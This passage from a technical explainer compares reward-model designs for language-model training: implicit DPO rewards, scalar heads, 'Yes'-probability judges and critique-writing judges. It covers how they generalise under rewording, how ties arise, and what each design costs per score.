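- A reward based on log-probabilities is harder to change, because the model has to alter the probabilities of many tokens.

At β = 0.05, a score difference of 1 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20, so training has to multiply the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The median rejected summary in their data has 30 tokens, so making each token about half as likely would be enough. Lowering the rejected response's probability is often the easier way to widen the gap, since tokens that already have a high probability can't rise much. The rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries generally fell during DPO training.

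### Why rewording affects implicit rewards

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared an implicit reward model with one that has a linear scalar head. They trained both from the same language model, on the same data and with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the reward.

Their theory starts from one gradient step. With a frozen body, training on a preference pair changes a scalar head's score for some other response, with hidden state h, by

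η (1 − σ(Δ)) h · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate and Δ is the score difference within the training pair. The words in the new response matter only through its hidden state. If the body gives similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, a paraphrase of the chosen response gains too.

In the implicit model, the unembedding layer has a separate row for each token, and the update depends on which tokens occur. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word review of a good film, and the model gives "great" and "excellent" a probability of 0.5 each. A training pair prefers "great" to "awful". Gradient descent raises the logit of "great" by some amount k, lowers that of "awful" by k, and leaves the other rows alone. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the log-probabilities change as follows:

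| Word | In the training pair | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| great | chosen | +0.5k |
| awful | rejected | −1.5k |
| excellent | no | −0.5k |
| terrible | no | −0.5k |

Although "excellent" means nearly the same as the chosen word, it loses exactly as much reward as "terrible", so the model has learned nothing about which of these two is better.

Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token responses and a frozen body, the implicit reward model gives equal rewards to any two tokens absent from the training responses, however long training lasts. Its accuracy on such pairs therefore stays at 50%, counting ties as half correct. A scalar head can rank these tokens correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones in the same direction as in the training data. In practice, responses have many tokens and training updates the body, so the proof identifies a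 mechanism but does not predict the size of its effect.

In a small experiment with full training, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, and the rejected ones disagreed. Each kind had four responses for training and two paraphrases for testing. Across four language models and three seeds, the scalar-head and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the scalar-head model was still right every time, while the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time.

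An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and the wording of the test may explain it. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My judgement:", and both chosen paraphrases begin with "My response would be". A model that had learned to lower the probability of "My" as the first word would penalise every chosen paraphrase. The theory predicts that the model would learn this kind of superficial cue, but with different paraphrases the accuracy might have been closer to 50%.

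The team then tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. They trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in one setting and 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions, in the other. They also trained a third type of model, which scores a response by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

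| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Probability of "Yes" | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar to training | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Similar to training | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths in a different style | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
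| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

When only the wording changed, the scalar head beat the implicit reward by 6 points on reworded chat responses and by 47 points on maths solutions from another benchmark. It was also 11 points better on ordinary UltraFeedback test pairs. Razin and colleagues argue that testing on these pairs is similar to testing on reworded responses, because they cover the same kinds of issue as the training pairs in different words.

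The "Yes" model was also much more robust to rewording than the implicit model, as expected of a score that depends on a single hidden state. It was 7 points behind the scalar head on maths in a different style and 6 points ahead on chat and code. The two models were trained with different losses, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the head alone.

The implicit reward did better than the scalar head when the test subject differed from the training data. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 73.7% on RewardBench's maths pairs, while the scalar head was near chance at 51.3%. On code, it scored 83.0% against 75.4%. The two scored about the same on RewardMATH. After training on maths, the implicit reward scored 74.0% on code and the scalar head 60.4%. The theory of token-level cues doesn't explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. A developer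 whose reward model will score subjects that differ from its training data therefore has a reason to test both.

Each test set has about 200 pairs, so gaps of two or three points could be due to the choice of pairs. The training sets are also small. More data would cover more ways of wording a good response, which might help the implicit model. However, Huang and colleagues still saw a gap with almost 93,000 pairs.

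### Other explanations for the gap

One popular explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task. To give a correct response a high reward, it has to make that response more likely, so it seems to need the ability to write correct answers as well as recognise them.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still rarely generate a correct response. They start from the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct response now has a reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the new model ranks every pair correctly, but the probability of a correct response has grown by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = β, that factor is about 2.7, so if the reference model generates a correct response once in a billion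 attempts, the new model does so at most 2.7 times in a billion.

The bound is weak for large margins. With β = 0.01, the value in their experiments, a margin of 1 point allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰. But perfect accuracy needs only a margin above zero, and an experiment confirmed that a model can rank answers well without being able to write a correct one. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 graphs with ten points each, the implicit model based on Pythia 1B picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, and the scalar head did so in 98.0%. When the team asked the implicit model to write a route for each graph, it never produced a valid one.

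They also tested whether the gap arises because the implicit reward uses the hidden states in the middle of a response and the standard scalar head doesn't. A scalar head trained on the average of all the response's hidden states behaved much like the standard one. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward also made little difference. Both tests used only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback.

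These results also bear on the causes that Huang and colleagues suspected. The averaged scalar head is evidence against the idea that using every token is itself the problem. The pattern also persisted when Razin and colleagues tried higher and lower values of β. As for difficult optimisation, both of their types of model reached over 99% training accuracy, so the implicit models learned the training data but failed to generalise. But these models were trained for five epochs on a small dataset. Slow learning could still contribute in a single pass through a large one, as in the summarization experiment.

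### Using an implicit reward in training

An implicit reward model is of limited use for reinforcement learning on the model it came from. Suppose a policy trains on the implicit reward with a KL penalty whose coefficient is β′, measured against the same reference. By the formula for the best policy, its probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(β/β′).

If β′ = β, the reference cancels and the result is π, the DPO model the developer already has. A smaller penalty pushes the policy further in the direction DPO took, which also amplifies DPO's mistakes. The reward can still help the developer train a different policy, filter data, or pick the best of several responses.

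Razin and colleagues also found that the implicit reward separates the two responses in a pair less than the scalar head does, which is a disadvantage for reinforcement learning. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of all scores was 0.81 for the implicit reward and 1.01 for the scalar head. In earlier theoretical work, Razin had shown that rewards with little variation give policy-gradient algorithms a weak signal. Razin and colleagues trained no policies in this comparison, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

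Scoring with an implicit reward also takes two networks, while a scalar head needs only one. PPO already runs a reference model for the KL penalty, so if the implicit reward uses the same reference, one forward pass provides the reference probabilities for both, and the second network adds no extra computation.

### Judgements written before the score

A generative reward model can also write an assessment, or critique, before it gives its verdict. It works through these steps:

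1. The program gives the model the prompt, the response and an instruction to assess it.
2. The model writes a critique token by token, for example by redoing a calculation and comparing the result.
3. The model gives a verdict, and the program reads a score from the probability of "yes", from a number in the text, or from the choice between two responses.

In a hybrid design, the model writes a critique, and a scalar head then produces a score in place of a written verdict. The head reads the hidden state at the end of the critique, and that state can depend on the prompt, the response and the critique. The model needs the unembedding layer as well as the scalar head because it uses the unembedding layer to write the critique.

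The argument for writing a critique before the verdict is that it gives the model more computation. With a scalar head, a 32-layer model gets 32 layers of computation at the final token, whether the response is a greeting or a long proof. Each token of a critique adds another pass, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. Cobbe and colleagues found that a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 5.2% when it gave only the final answer. Checking a solution may take less work than finding one, so the gain for a reward model could be smaller. The "Yes" models of Razin and colleagues wrote nothing before the verdict, so their results don't show how well a critique works.

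Training a model to write critiques is harder than training a scalar head, because preference labels show which verdict was right but not which critique was sound. Rewarding every critique that leads to the right verdict also rewards faulty arguments that happen to reach it. The GSM8K verifier's labels had the same problem, because some solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning.

A written critique also makes the score random, since the model samples its words. Suppose each response's scores are normally distributed across critiques with a standard deviation of 0.8, and one response is truly 1 point better than another. With one critique each, the better response gets the higher score 81% of the time. Averaging eight critiques for each response raises this to 99%. Averaging doesn't help if every critique overlooks the same mistake.

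Reward models that output whole numbers or categories produce many ties. Lian and colleagues tested existing video reward models that give integers from 1 to 5 or labels such as "good" and "bad". In judging how well videos matched their prompts, UnifiedReward had an accuracy of 16.5% and LiFT had 1.8%, mostly because tied pairs counted as errors. In GRPO, a group of responses with identical scores gives the policy nothing to learn from. A developer can avoid most ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a rating of 3 and 0.6 to a rating of 4, the score is 3.6.

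### Cost per score

The table compares the designs for an 8-billion-parameter model with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token response. It assumes 2 operations per parameter per token, as before, and 300-token critiques, and it ignores the few tokens of the question. The program processes the prompt and response once and reuses the result for every critique.

| Design | Trillion operations | Tokens written one after another |
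|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 16 | 0 |
| "Yes" against "no" | 16 | 0 or 1 |
| Implicit reward with a reference | 32 | 0 |
| One critique | 21 | 300 |
| Eight critiques in parallel | 54 | 300 |

One critique adds only 30% to the computation but much more to the waiting time. A model with a scalar head processes all 1,000 tokens at once, while writing a critique takes 300 steps in sequence. In 16-bit precision, each step reads about 16 GB of weights, so a GPU that reads 3,000 GB per second needs at least 1.6 seconds for the whole critique. The GPU can write critiques for many responses at the same time, so the delay matters less in large batches than when a user is waiting.

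Judges that compare two responses directly can require far more computation. Ranking 16 responses by comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, while a model that scores each response separately needs only 16. A knockout tournament reduces this to 15 comparisons if the developer needs only the winner, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response.

The scalar head works best when a program needs a great many scores, the quality being judged is visible on a single reading, and there are enough comparisons to train on. A critique is most promising when the judgement depends on intermediate work, such as checking a proof or comparing a summary with a long source, and each score is valuable enough to justify the wait. A fair comparison starts both from the same checkpoint, trains them on the same labels and gives them the same computing budget. Matching the budget might mean comparing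 a model that writes critiques with a larger scalar model or an ensemble. The final test is again a short reinforcement-learning trial with each, because a policy may learn to exploit one sooner than the other.

### Choices in projects from 2025 and 2026

In these two years, developers reported several scalar reward models for qualities that a program can't check, including the Nemotron-Cascade and CRISP reward models. Lian and colleagues, who worked with Tencent's Hunyuan group, also kept a scalar output for judging whether videos are physically plausible. Training the HunyuanVideo generator with their reward model raised a benchmark score for the realism of human figures from 0.843 to 0.900. Under the same settings, training with VideoAlign, an earlier reward model that applies a linear layer to a special token, raised the score to 0.870.

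For competition maths, ByteDance's VC-PPO project used an answer checker instead. A reward head's accuracy on such problems matters mainly when there is no reference answer or when a developer wants to judge the reasoning as well as the result.

CRISP combined the two ways of judging by training small scalar models on an automatic evaluator's labels. The slow evaluator runs once for each training example, and the fast scalar models score the many responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning. The scalar models can inherit the evaluator's errors, so people should still check some of the labels.
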